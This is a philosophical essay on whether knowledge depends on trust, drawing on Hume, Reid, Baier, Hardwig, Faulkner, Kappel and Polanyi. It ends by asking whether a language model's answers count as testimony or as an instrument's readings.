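# Whether knowledge depends on trust, and whether a machine can be trusted as a source of it

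## What it means to know something on another's word

The epistemology of testimony is the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things from what others tell them. Much of what anyone knows comes this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) gives how babies are born, how the blood circulates and the geography of the world as examples of things people do not learn by looking for themselves. Philosophers have long argued over what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker and how much that depends on trust. The argument now also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because many people ask them questions.

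A person cannot remember her own birth, so she relies for its date on her parents, or on a certificate that a clerk filled in from someone's report. She has probably never checked it in any other way. Similarly, when a doctor looks at a blood count and tells a patient that he has anaemia, the patient could look at the same numbers but could not say what they mean. Both people would ordinarily say that they know, and the philosopher John Hardwig has argued that dependence like theirs makes trust a condition of knowledge.

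Philosophers call this kind of telling testimony, whether or not it happens in court. To testify is to tell someone that something is so, in a way that invites them to believe it on the speaker's word. The speaker is the testifier. An example from Immanuel Kant shows why the invitation matters. A man with no plans to travel packs a suitcase in front of somebody to make them think he is leaving. He has planted misleading evidence, but he has not told anyone anything. If he says "I am leaving town", he asks the hearer to believe him and takes responsibility for the truth of what he said.

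On the usual first definition, a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and her grounds, or justification, are good enough that she is not right by luck. A patient who guesses correctly that he has anaemia has a true belief but no justification. If a careful doctor works from a contaminated sample, her patient may have a justified belief that is false. Now suppose the doctor mixes up two patients' files and tells each of them that he has anaemia, and by chance both do. Each patient believes something true on the word of a competent doctor, but most philosophers would deny that either knows it. A hearer can therefore do everything right and still lack knowledge because of a problem on the speaker's side that he could not have detected.

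### Why a hearer may believe a speaker

People sometimes say false things, either because they are mistaken or because they are lying. A hearer therefore depends on the speaker's competence (being right often enough on the kind of question asked) and her sincerity (saying what she takes to be true), and in ordinary conversation he can seldom check either. This raises the question of why her word alone should be a reason to believe anything, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony calls the Vulnerability Problem. The entry reduces the problem to a simple case in which one stranger utters one sentence, with no second witness, no special expertise and no professional duty to be accurate.

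Reductionists hold that the hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. On their view, testimony justifies belief only because perception, memory and inference have already shown that testimony of this sort tends to be true, so its authority "reduces" to theirs. The classic source is *Of Miracles* (1748), in which the Scottish philosopher David Hume saw no built-in link between a report and the fact it reports. He thought people believe witnesses because they have usually found that reports match the facts. In his view, experience has also taught them that human beings have fairly good memories, tend to tell the truth and feel shame when caught in a falsehood.

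Hume's method for weighing mixed evidence is to subtract the smaller number of instances from the larger and let the strength of belief depend on the difference. A hundred instances against fifty leave a hearer in doubt, while a hundred against one leave him fairly sure. He should be more doubtful when witnesses contradict each other, when they are few, when they have an interest in what they affirm, and when they either hesitate or protest too much. The content of the report matters too. Hume imagined an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, and held that the prince reasoned correctly, since nothing in his experience resembled it. But the prince was wrong about frost, so a hearer who follows Hume's method will sometimes reject a true report.

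A more serious problem is that Hume's rule calls for observed matches between reports and facts, and nobody has personally observed enough of them to cover geography, medicine and history. Someone who checks whether geographers are reliable will mostly consult other geographers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that hearers have more evidence than they notice. People act on what they hear, so false reports tend to come to light. Lying risks the speaker's reputation and seldom benefits them. Hearers also reject wildly implausible reports, such as a snowstorm in Miami Beach in July, and speakers know this, so they rarely try them. People remember false reports more than true ones, which makes testimony look worse than it is. This is a good reply, though a critic can raise the same problem again, because a fair amount of that evidence also reached the hearer by testimony.

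Anti-reductionists deny that the hearer needs such evidence first. They treat testimony as a basic source of justification, like perception. A person may believe her eyes without first proving that they are reliable, and she may believe a speaker in the same way. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, attributed this to two natural dispositions. Speakers tend to tell the truth unless something tempts them not to, and hearers tend to believe them, which Reid called the principle of credulity. His best argument for this principle is that if people came to believe testimony by collecting evidence, small children would believe the least and experienced adults the most, whereas children in fact believe nearly everything and learn from experience to hold back. Reid added that nobody could teach a child who believed nothing without proof.

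That argument is about how belief begins, and a habit can be universal without being justified. Reid defends the habit by comparing testimony with the senses. *Reid on Testimony and Perception* describes his position as being that people should trust both unless there is reason to think them untrustworthy. Reid granted that both sometimes mislead, but replied that every human faculty does. Anyone who rejects this default for testimony therefore has to explain why they keep it for the senses.

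Later philosophers have stated the default as a rule that, under normal conditions, it is correct for a hearer to accept what a speaker asserts unless the hearer has special reasons to object. For example, a driver who asks a stranger the way to a petrol station, and then asks a second person while the stranger looks on, faintly insults the stranger.

A reductionist can accept this rule too, because the background evidence for ordinary human testimony is so good. The two sides disagree when that evidence is missing, as it is for a new kind of speaker. A reductionist then wants a track record before believing anything the speaker says, and Hume's reasons for trusting testimony don't help, because they rest on facts about human memory and shame. An anti-reductionist has to decide whether conditions are still "normal", and the rule does not settle that. The rule also gets weaker as its exceptions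 get broader, and it forbids nothing if anything can count as a special reason to object.

### Reliance and trust

Believing a speaker could be no more than relying on her, as one relies on a clock. Philosophers use "reliance" to mean acting or believing on the expectation that a person or thing will perform as needed. Reliance does not require certainty, since someone can rely on the weather holding and plan a picnic around it while having doubts. On most accounts, trust is reliance plus a further attitude.

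The standard way to tell trust from reliance comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who considered in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) how we respond when things go wrong. Kant kept such regular habits that, the story goes, his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had overslept one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. They relied on him for the time but did not trust him for it. Katherine Hawley later gave a similar example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. If a shelf gives way under a vase, it makes sense to feel disappointed but not betrayed. If a friend promised to hold the vase and then wandered off, it would make sense to feel betrayed. The test is which reaction would be fitting, regardless of what people actually feel.

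Baier also wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." She imagined customers who learn that someone has poisoned food on the shelves of their local shop. They may have to go on buying there, and may count on new security guards to frighten off the poisoner.

The difference between trust and reliance can be explained by two senses of "expect", which Dormandy (2020) illustrates in *An Overview of Trust and Some Key Epistemological Applications* with an example about washing the dishes. A woman who has worked late may expect that her partner will do the dishes, since he usually does on such nights, without expecting it of him, because it is her turn. On another night she may expect it of him, since it is his turn, but predict that he will forget. Relying on someone requires only the prediction. Most philosophers think that trust involves expecting something of somebody, which is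 why a failure can wrong the person who trusted.

Trust also means leaving the other person some room. A man who trusts his friend to drive straight home, but then tails her car the whole way, has stopped trusting her. People also talk of trusting shelves and software, and many social scientists use "trust" to mean prediction alone, but here the word keeps its narrower sense. Some, including Kelsall (2024) in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, dispute even the idea that trust is a kind of reliance.

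The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. The person who trusts has the attitude, and whoever deserves that trust has the property. People trust swindlers and often fail to trust strangers who are honest. Even trust based on good evidence can be misplaced. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes someone whose trust is justified by performance reports but misplaced because the reports are forged. Both trust and trustworthiness are usually relative to a task, so a patient may trust his doctor about his blood but not about his savings.

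Philosophers disagree most about what this further attitude is. On Baier's goodwill account, to trust someone is to rely on her good will towards you. On Hawley's commitment account, it is to believe that she is committed to doing something and to count on her to honour that commitment. On the responsiveness account, which Karen Jones and others defend, it is to expect that she will treat the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to do it.

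None of these accounts of trust has prevailed. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her, so trust must involve more than relying on good will. Hawley's account handles well the case of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and leaves the extra for others. They rely on the leftovers, but he never committed himself to feeding anyone, so trust is not involved. Her notion of commitment is broad. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* explains that a best friend may never have promised support in hard times, yet feeling betrayed would be correct if that friend failed to show up.

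The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust describes Andrew Kirton's counterexample to Hawley. After his ship sank, an enlisted sailor was struggling in the water while the officers sat fairly safe on lifeboats. He trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, and he felt betrayed when they followed it. The responsiveness account has a different problem. It seems to require that the trusted person know someone is counting on her, but people apparently trust others who don't know this. Some philosophers conclude that there are several kinds of trust, though most are still looking for what unites them. Whether a machine can be trusted depends a good deal on which account is right.

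### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that produces text, and engineers make one by training it on text. They collect a very large body of writing, including web pages, books and computer code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

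At the start the parameters are random and the predictions are worthless. The training program runs the calculation on a passage, compares the prediction with the token that follows, and shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After a vast number of these corrections the predictions become very good, which requires the parameters to reflect a lot about grammar, arithmetic and the world that the texts describe. But at this stage the program checks predictions only against the text, so a falsehood that many people have written down counts as a good prediction.

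After this training alone, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions. Developers then train it further to answer questions, a stage they call post-training. People compare answers and mark the better one, or an automatic check marks a sum or a piece of code as right or wrong. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of answers that score well more probable. Developers increasingly seek improvements in post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts.

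When a user asks something, the system joins the question to the developer's instructions and the conversation so far into one text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. This repeats until the program picks a marker that ends the answer. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers. Many systems also generate working before the answer, or run a web search and add the results to the text. Either can change the answer, since each new token depends on the text before it.

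If the training texts include a famous person's birthday thousands of times, the right date will get nearly all the probability. For an obscure person whose birthday appeared once or never, the probability may spread over many dates that would fit the sentence. The program can still pick one, and the result may read as smoothly as the correct sentence about the famous person, unless a search has put the real date into the text or post-training has made "I don't know" the likelier continuation.

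## The argument that knowledge depends on trust

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies. In *Epistemic Dependence*, John Hardwig (1985) opened his argument that knowledge depends on trust with this example. He listed other things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it for one lifetime and much of it takes years of training to understand.

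He called this situation epistemic dependence. A person is epistemically dependent when she has good reason to believe something only because someone else has the evidence for it. Hardwig's argument that such beliefs can be rational, and can even amount to knowledge, runs roughly like this:

1. One person has good evidence for a claim, and a second person has none.
2. The second person has good reasons to think that the first has good evidence.
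3. Anyone in the second person's position has a good reason to believe the claim.
4. Much of science consists of results that every scientist involved accepts partly for this kind of reason.
5. Those results are knowledge.
6. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only a community can know it.

The third step needs the most defence. Suppose a cancer researcher tells a man that laetrile, a substance once promoted as a cancer treatment, does not cure cancer, but doesn't show him the studies. He has good reasons to think that she is an authority, but those reasons concern her and not laetrile. Hardwig found this an odd kind of reason because it adds nothing to the case against laetrile. If the man tells his sister and she tells a friend, the chain still has to start with someone who has the evidence.

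Many philosophers would say that an expert's word is evidence, since experts are right more often than other people. Hardwig disagreed but thought the disagreement mattered little. Whether or not the man's reason for his belief is called evidence, he has it only because the researcher has hers.

Someone who relies on other people's research may be unable to do it himself, to judge it, or even to follow it. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus, and he suspected that he could never obtain the evidence for relativity however hard he tried. He still thought it rational to believe in relativity. If it were not, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society found out more.

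An alternative to trusting others is to think for oneself, which Kant gave as a rule for avoiding error. Hardwig replied that anyone who did this on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient can check on her doctor by asking other doctors about him, but then she depends on them. She can object to what he tells her, but only someone with his training can judge whether the objection is any good. Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson will usually defer to the experts and, where the best of them disagree, suspend belief if she can.

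He allowed one important exception. A layperson may refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test each other's arguments and will find a bad one whatever the motive behind it. A layperson cannot test the arguments, so she depends much more on the expert's honesty.

### An experiment with 99 authors

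Hardwig's evidence that scientists are in the same position as laypeople is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team fired a beam of high-energy photons (particles of light) into a chamber of hydrogen at the Stanford Linear Accelerator and looked for short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, a University of Tennessee physicist and one of the 99, explained to Hardwig how the team did the experiment.

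The experiment, published as a three-and-a-half-page article, was one of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. People spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator, and then some 50 physicists spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places analysed the data. They looked through millions of pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. The West Coast group handled about a third of the data, which took 40 physicists and technicians about 60 person-years.

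According to Bugg, no single university or national laboratory could have done the work. Many of the 99 authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the equipment. A physicist with the time and talent to repeat the experiment alone would have had no reason to, because Bugg expected another team to have a considerably better technique within three years.

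Hardwig admitted that this was an extreme case, though less so in particle physics. Of the 42 articles on particles and fields that *Physical Review Letters* published over three months in 1983, only five had a single author. Scientists also commonly depend on one another in ordinary research. A footnote that cites another study is usually an appeal to authority, and scientists do not normally repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong.

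An example with five people illustrates his general point. Ann knows one fact and Ben knows another. Carl knows that Ann knows hers, and he works out what follows from it. Dora knows that Ben and Carl are right, and she sees that Ben's fact and Carl's result together imply a conclusion. Ed knows only that Dora knows the conclusion. If this is the only way to reach the conclusion, nobody has all the evidence for it, which raises the question of whether anybody knows it.

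A sceptic can deny that anyone knows the conclusion, but then much of modern science is not knowledge, which Hardwig found unattractive. The remaining options are that Dora and Ed know the conclusion "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or that the five of them know it as a community although none of them knows it individually. The second option would preserve the old idea that a knower must have the evidence, but the knower would be the community rather than a person. Hardwig left the choice to the reader, and closed by remarking that either way even our rationality rests on trust.

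### Why character comes in as well as skill

Hardwig developed that closing remark in a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), which *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014) summarises and tries to repair. On Hardwig's account, someone is trustworthy on a subject if she reports her beliefs about it truthfully and is competent and conscientious. Truthfulness and conscientiousness are matters of character. A very skilled physicist is no use to her colleagues if she does not bother to check her data or if she invents it.

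A colleague of Bugg's in Tennessee who reads the West Coast group's measurements did not see them made. The measurements support the team's conclusion only if the group really made them, and made them with care. She therefore has to accept that the group was honest as well as able before she can treat the measurements as evidence. In this sense trust comes before the evidence, which is why Hardwig held that scientists have "no alternative to trust", including trust in one another's character.

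He considered whether something other than character could keep scientists honest, such as the fear that fraud would ruin them. But he thought self-interest could not keep everyone honest, because cheats are caught too seldom and researchers deal with any one colleague too few times. He also doubted that the rules and safeguards of science would detect or prevent most fraud. Kappel notes that Jonathan Adler and Alvin Goldman found this too pessimistic, since scientists may have good evidence that other parts of science are trustworthy. The physics paper gives them some support. If another team was going to measure the same thing better within three years, a badly wrong result had a fair chance of being discovered. That would be less likely for a minor result that nobody planned to measure again.

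The argument itself also has a gap. In 1991 Hardwig relied on the principle that if one person knows that another knows something, then the first knows it too. Kappel points out that this is hardly controversial. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if Ed knows that Dora knows the conclusion, he can infer that it is true. But the principle does not involve trust. It applies only to someone who already knows that her source is knowledgeable, and such a person does not obviously need to trust anyone.

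Kappel therefore thinks that Hardwig was really writing about a different situation, in which team members lack enough evidence to know that the others have done their parts properly, but see no sign that anything is wrong and accept one another's results. If they can have knowledge in that situation, something other than evidence about their colleagues must help explain how.

### Three claims about knowledge and trust

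"Knowledge depends on trust" can mean at least three things, and the physics experiment does not support them equally.

The practical claim is that people, with the time and abilities they have, could know very little without trusting others. The experiment is excellent evidence that people must depend on others, since no member of the team could have done it alone.

The claim that knowledge depends on trust in principle is stronger, because it means that nobody could have knowledge without trust, even with unlimited time, money and talent. Hardwig's example cannot establish this, because a physicist who lived for a thousand years might build her own accelerator and look at every picture herself. She would not have to take the West Coast group's word for anything.

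The reliance claim is weaker than either. It holds that knowledge requires people to depend on others but does not require them to trust anyone in the sense that makes betrayal possible. On this view, the physicist in Tennessee could count on her colleagues just as she counts on the hydrogen chamber. Hardwig described the horror that spreads among scientists when someone exposes a fraud, which suggests that they feel betrayed and so had been trusting each other. But this reaction is evidence of how scientists regard their colleagues, and does not show that they would have known less if they had merely relied on them.

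The reliance claim gets most of its appeal from an objection to the other two.

### Does trust add anything to evidence?

The objection is that a hearer doesn't need trust if she has evidence that the speaker is reliable, and that trusting him without such evidence is irrational. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has made a version of this objection, and Wallbank and Reisner develop it in *Trust, Testimony, and Reasons for Belief* with an example about coffee.

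Suppose a woman says she can taste a coffee's extraction yield, the percentage of the ground coffee that has dissolved into the cup. Her saying so is no evidence that she can. But if people test her against an instrument over many cups and find her highly accurate, they have good reason to believe her when she says that a new cup has a yield of 21%. That reason consists of her track record and her statement. Trusting her as well does not seem to justify any more confidence in the figure, because their trust rests on the same track record, and treating it as a further reason would count the record twice.

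Suppose that nobody has tested her, but somebody trusts her anyway because she seems like a decent person. This may well be good for their friendship, but it does not make 21% any more likely to be right. Wallbank and Reisner compare this to a billionaire offering someone gold for trusting a particular person. The gold would be a reason to trust that person, but it would not make what they say any more likely to be true.

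Gathering evidence can also damage trust, as when a man follows his friend's car to see whether she drives straight home. So it is hard to support trust with evidence, because the more thoroughly someone checks, the less they seem to be trusting.

This objection would defeat the view that trust is an extra piece of evidence. Defenders of trust can accept this, but they have to show that trust contributes to knowledge in some other way.

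### Faulkner's reply: trust as a reason to believe

Faulkner (2020), in *Testimony and Trust*, argues that a hearer can have two different reasons to believe a speaker. She can treat what he says as evidence, like a thermometer reading, and ask how often such statements turn out to be true. Or she can accept his assurance. When someone tells her something, he takes responsibility for her being right about it, and he expects her to believe it because he has told her. In Kant's example, a man who packs a suitcase gives onlookers evidence that he is leaving town, but he gives them an assurance only if he says that he is leaving.

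Liars give assurances too, and Faulkner brings in trust to deal with this problem. On his version of the responsiveness account, the hearer is optimistic about the speaker's motives and abilities, and so presumes that he will tell her the truth because she is depending on him. This presumption is weaker than a belief, and she can keep it for a while without evidence, or even against some evidence. With it, she can reasonably accept his assurance. Her belief is justified if he knows what he is talking about and is honest with her, but unjustified if he is lying, even though it was reasonable for her to believe him.

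Lackey objects that people choose whom to trust based on what they already believe about them, and that if they did not, it would be a matter of luck when the speaker turned out to be honest. The background beliefs then seem to provide all the justification. Faulkner grants that hearers may always have enough background evidence to justify believing a speaker, but he answers that having evidence is different from believing because of it. A woman with plenty of evidence that her husband is truthful may still believe him simply because he told her.

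That seems right as a description of how people listen to each other, but it is less clear whether listening this way gives them knowledge. Guy Longworth raises this problem in Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues' *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (2012). Suppose that knowledge requires decisive reasons to think something is true, and that a hearer has no such reasons apart from her faith in the speaker. If faith provides only practical reasons, it looks as though she cannot know what she has heard. Longworth borrows Kant's example of a doctor who must treat a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. The doctor looks at the symptoms, can think of nothing better than consumption, and acts on that diagnosis. He has good reason to settle on it, but he does not know that it is correct.

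Faulkner can reply that trust was never meant to supply the decisive reason. As Longworth explains his position, trust leads the hearer to accept what the speaker says, which gives her access to reasons that do not depend on her trust. The speaker's own grounds make the hearer's belief knowledge. This division is reasonable, and Hardwig's patient already knew things in much the same way. But it gives trust a modest role, because the speaker's grounds would have been just as good if the hearer had accepted the same words for an equally sensible reason that involved no trust.

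Faulkner's favourite hard case is a friend accused of a crime who asks you to believe she is innocent, although the evidence points to her guilt. It seems possible to trust her anyway, so trust cannot just be a prediction from the evidence. But even if she is innocent, someone who believes her against the evidence does not seem to know that she is.

### Kappel's reply: trust that tracks reliability

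Kappel takes a different approach and removes the warm feelings from the account. He defines trust in a source as a disposition to accept what it says on a subject, where this disposition does not itself rest on a belief that the source is trustworthy. It might come from liking someone, from habit or from training in a particular field. Such trust leads to knowledge, he argues, when it meets three conditions:

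- The source really is trustworthy, which means competent on the subject and sincere.
- The trust is discriminating, so that it tends to pick out trustworthy sources and does not extend to everybody.
- The trust is sensitive to warning signs, so that the person would stop believing if she came across strong enough evidence that the source was unreliable or the claim false.

Each condition rules out a kind of lucky success. Someone who believes whatever she is told does not gain knowledge from an expert, because she would have believed a quack just as readily. Someone who still believes a doctor after learning that he forged his qualifications does not gain knowledge from him either, even if he happens to be right. A careful person who mistakes an unreliable source for a reliable one also lacks knowledge, even if the source happens to give her a true answer.

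The hearer does not have to check these conditions herself. In Kappel's view, the social system around her may do much of the sorting of trustworthy speakers from untrustworthy ones. The physicist in Tennessee probably could not say how other universities choose their staff. But if they mostly appoint competent and honest people, her habit of believing colleagues will usually lead her to the truth.

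This avoids the objection that trust without evidence is irrational, but only if process reliabilism is correct. Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified when it is formed by a reliable method, whether or not the believer has evidence that the method is reliable. Most people could not prove that their memory is reliable, yet they know what they had for breakfast. Kappel thinks accepting a trustworthy person's word can work in the same way. He does not defend process reliabilism itself, which has many critics. They commonly object that it can count a belief as justified when the believer could give no good reason for holding it.

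His account also changes what "trust" means. The disposition he describes can be directed at an institution or a tradition, and it need not involve any particular attitude towards the source, such as expecting something of it or being ready to feel betrayed if it fails. Under the definitions used here, that is closer to reliance. Kappel would not mind, since he thinks philosophers use "trust" for several different things. But if his account explains how the physicist knows what her colleagues found, it supports the reliance claim, because she would then need to accept what they say in a way that responds to whether they are reliable, but would not need the attitude that Baier and Faulkner describe.

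### Learning before one is able to judge

The argument that knowledge depends on trust in principle is stronger when it starts with learners. A physicist with unlimited time could check her colleagues' work because she already knows physics, but someone who knows nothing yet lacks the knowledge needed to check what others say.

Wallbank and Reisner limit their own objection with the example of a woman who cannot read and joins an adult literacy class. She can see that some people read, because they follow written directions and arrive where they meant to go. But she cannot tell whether her teacher reads well, since she cannot compare what the teacher says about a page with what is on it. She decides to trust the teacher and learns the alphabet. Later, when she can read grammar books, she finds that the teacher has a poor vocabulary and is often wrong about punctuation.

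The two philosophers suggest that, early on, her trust gave her a real reason to believe her teacher, because trusting a teacher is an effective way to learn. The reason lapses once she can assess the evidence. They suggest this cautiously, and require the learner to have evidence that the relevant community regards the teacher as an expert. A critic might say that this evidence, rather than her trust, gives her the reason to believe. I can notice that a driving instructor's pupils pass, for instance, without trusting his good nature. Her case shows more clearly that a learner has to accept a good deal before she can test it.

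Childhood is the most general case of this dependence on trust. Reid observed that small children believe nearly everything they are told. *Hinge trust* (Coliva 2025) starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* and describes the most basic form of trust as a stance that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. Through this trust, people acquire what philosophers call hinges, the commitments that have to stay fixed while they investigate anything else. A common example is that the earth existed long before we were born. If Coliva is right, a child cannot begin by collecting evidence about her parents' reliability, because she cannot yet weigh it. Knowledge therefore develops out of trust, even if an adult could later find independent support for much of what she learned as a child.

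The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi went further, arguing that trained scientists never entirely leave this position. His central idea was tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that we cannot put into words. In *Knowing your robot*, Héder recounts Polanyi's memory of a medical school class on lung X-rays. The professor could not say exactly what students should look for. Those who specialised in radiology still learned to see it by looking at pictures while he pointed things out, and they showed this by correctly identifying features in new images.

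Students who learn this way have to follow their teacher before they can see why he is right. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi wrote that an apprentice follows a master because he trusts the master's way of doing things, even when the apprentice cannot explain why it works. In doing so, the apprentice picks up rules that the master himself may not know. Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reprints the passage.

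Polanyi thought the same holds for inquiry as a whole. Scientists rely on skills and standards they cannot fully spell out, and anyone who stopped to examine all of them at once would be unable to carry on. In *The Stability of Beliefs* he said that he could keep giving his reasons for believing in science indefinitely, but that statements of fact could never fully justify the belief. He did not think doubt was a way around this. The Polanyi scholar Phil Mullins quotes him as saying in 1948 that scepticism "cannot in itself ever discover anything new", since the power to discover must come from belief.

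This is a plausible account of how people become scientists, but it explains less about when they are right. An apprentice astrologer also follows his master on trust and picks up unwritten rules. Polanyi accepted that such commitments are fallible. Héder reports that Polanyi relied on evolution to weed out the bad ones, since creatures that misjudge reality too often do not survive. That test is very slow and does not help much with a claim about charmed particles. The radiology students had a better test, because someone already knew what was in the images and could mark their answers.

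It also matters what is being trusted. An apprentice trusts a person, who could exploit him, whereas a scientist only relies on her own eyesight or judgement. Polanyi and Coliva make a good case that all inquiry begins with things that nobody has checked. But a being who started with mature faculties and never needed a teacher could begin that way without depending on anyone else's honesty.

### The claim that survives

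The practical claim holds, with one change. People could know very little if they did not accept what others tell them, often without being able to check either the claim or the person making it, as the physics experiment shows. To gain knowledge this way, however, they need sources that are in fact trustworthy, and they must not believe indiscriminately. Faulkner is probably right that people usually accept each other's word in a spirit of trust, and this explains why a lie wrongs the person who believed it. But a physicist who expected nothing of her colleagues as people, and relied on them only because their laboratory had a good record, could know their results equally well.

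The claim that knowledge depends in principle on trust holds only in a weaker form. Every inquirer has to start from something unchecked, and for human beings, who all begin as children, that includes what other people tell them. It does not follow that everything an adult knows must rest on trust in someone.

Hardwig's point about character is harder to dismiss than his critics suggest. Audits and penalties cannot entirely replace honesty, even if they remove the incentive to cheat, because somebody has to carry out the audit and report truthfully what it found. Auditing the auditors raises the same problem. Sometimes people can rely on fewer people's honesty by checking the claim itself, as when a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. They cannot do this for a measurement that 99 people made together and that no one will repeat, so whether a reader of the paper knows the result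 depends partly on whether people she has never met told the truth.

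## Deciding whether a machine is a speaker or an instrument

The physicist in Tennessee relied on the West Coast group's measurements, and so also on the hydrogen chamber the group used to make them. Someone who doubted the chamber would ask how it worked and whether it was working that day, but doubts about the group would concern its members' honesty as well as their skill.

A chatbot's answer resembles both a speaker's statement and an instrument's reading, because it comes in sentences but is produced by a calculation. Someone deciding whether to believe it has to settle which comparison to use, because each calls for different evidence. An instrument is a device whose output is evidence because of how it works. People believe a thermometer because they know that it responds to heat, or because it has agreed with other thermometers. They can believe a speaker on her word, and anti-reductionists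 think they may do so before they know anything about her. Nobody trusts an unfamiliar instrument that way. So if a chatbot is a speaker, a new user might be entitled to believe it until something looks wrong, but if it is an instrument, she needs evidence first.

### Why most theories of testimony exclude machines

Most philosophers who write about testimony hold that only persons can give it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions about testifiers: they must have intentions, be open to judgement as rational and responsible agents, and be people a hearer can trust in the full sense.

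Testimony may not require an intention to inform. Jennifer Lackey counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if the audience reasonably takes it to do so. The second condition covers Sylvia Plath's diaries, which she did not write for the public and which were published after her death. A chatbot's answer would seem to meet that condition too, but Lackey separately requires that testimony come from persons, who have desires and motives. Elizabeth Fricker likewise calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", though she allows that a passenger who learns that a machine is making the announcements still has the same grounds for believing them.

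Sanford Goldberg defends the assumption about judgement by pointing out that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer. The idea is old. According to the historian Steven Shapin, seventeenth-century English science relied on the word of gentlemen, because people thought gentlemen were free of the money worries that might tempt others to lie. An instrument cannot be trusted on that basis, because it has no such character.

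The assumption about trust comes from Baier's view that people, unlike artefacts, can betray us. On this view, a driver who says she trusts a bridge is really trusting the engineers who built it and the people who maintain it.

Freiman accepts that machines lack all three features. But they mostly concern the relationship between speaker and hearer, and a physicist who merely relied on her colleagues' good record could still know their results. So a theory can deny that a chatbot is a testifier without denying that people learn things from it. Freiman thinks this leaves a gap in the theory, and he fills it with a new concept, AI-testimony, which has three conditions:

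1. The output states a proposition, meaning a claim that can be true or false, or lets the hearer infer one.
2. An AI generated the proposition and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
3. Receiving it is like receiving testimony from a person. This is a matter of degree, since a talking humanoid robot is more like a person than a text message is.

If a phone reads out a text message from someone's brother, the testimony is the brother's. A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads is not the machine's testimony either, because a person composed it. Freiman's example of machine testimony is Helen, a virtual assistant that answered questions about COVID-19. When asked how many vaccine doses people had received, Helen took the figure from World Health Organization data and put it into a sentence that no human had thought of.

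Freiman's full definition adds that the proposition must be true, and under it, a person who receives such output obtains knowledge. This is too broad, because a language model may output the right birthday for an obscure person by luck. The answer would meet every condition, but the user would not know the birthday. The definition should also require that the system be reliable on the question asked, which matters more to a user than the other conditions.

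The definition may also be too narrow. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, imagines a student who has several language models each write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the one she likes best. Her professor sees that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. The essay might not count as AI-testimony, because a human was directly involved in choosing it.

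### Quasi-testimony and technological testimony

*Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller 2020) proposed an earlier account of what a machine's output has in common with testimony. It calls an output quasi-testimony if designers built the machine to produce output that sufficiently resembles testimony, and if the output conforms to a standard borrowed from, or close to, the standards for human testimony. Its example is an airport loudspeaker that announces when to board. Passengers predict that the announcement will be right, but they also think it ought to be right, and they feel entitled to complain if it sends them to the wrong gate. This reaction is the best argument for the concept, because people don't respond that way to natural evidence such as tree rings.

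Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, reply that the resemblance is superficial. They think a tsunami alarm would also count as quasi-testimony, although it uses no language. They also argue that the airport announcement is almost certainly traceable to people who meant passengers to hear it, whereas nobody can predict exactly what a language model will output, so it is hard to see how its makers could hold each answer to a standard. But an examiner can hold students to a standard without predicting their answers, and developers do something similar in post-training when they mark answers as right or wrong. That standard extends only as far as the marking, however, and a user rarely knows whether the marking covered questions like hers.

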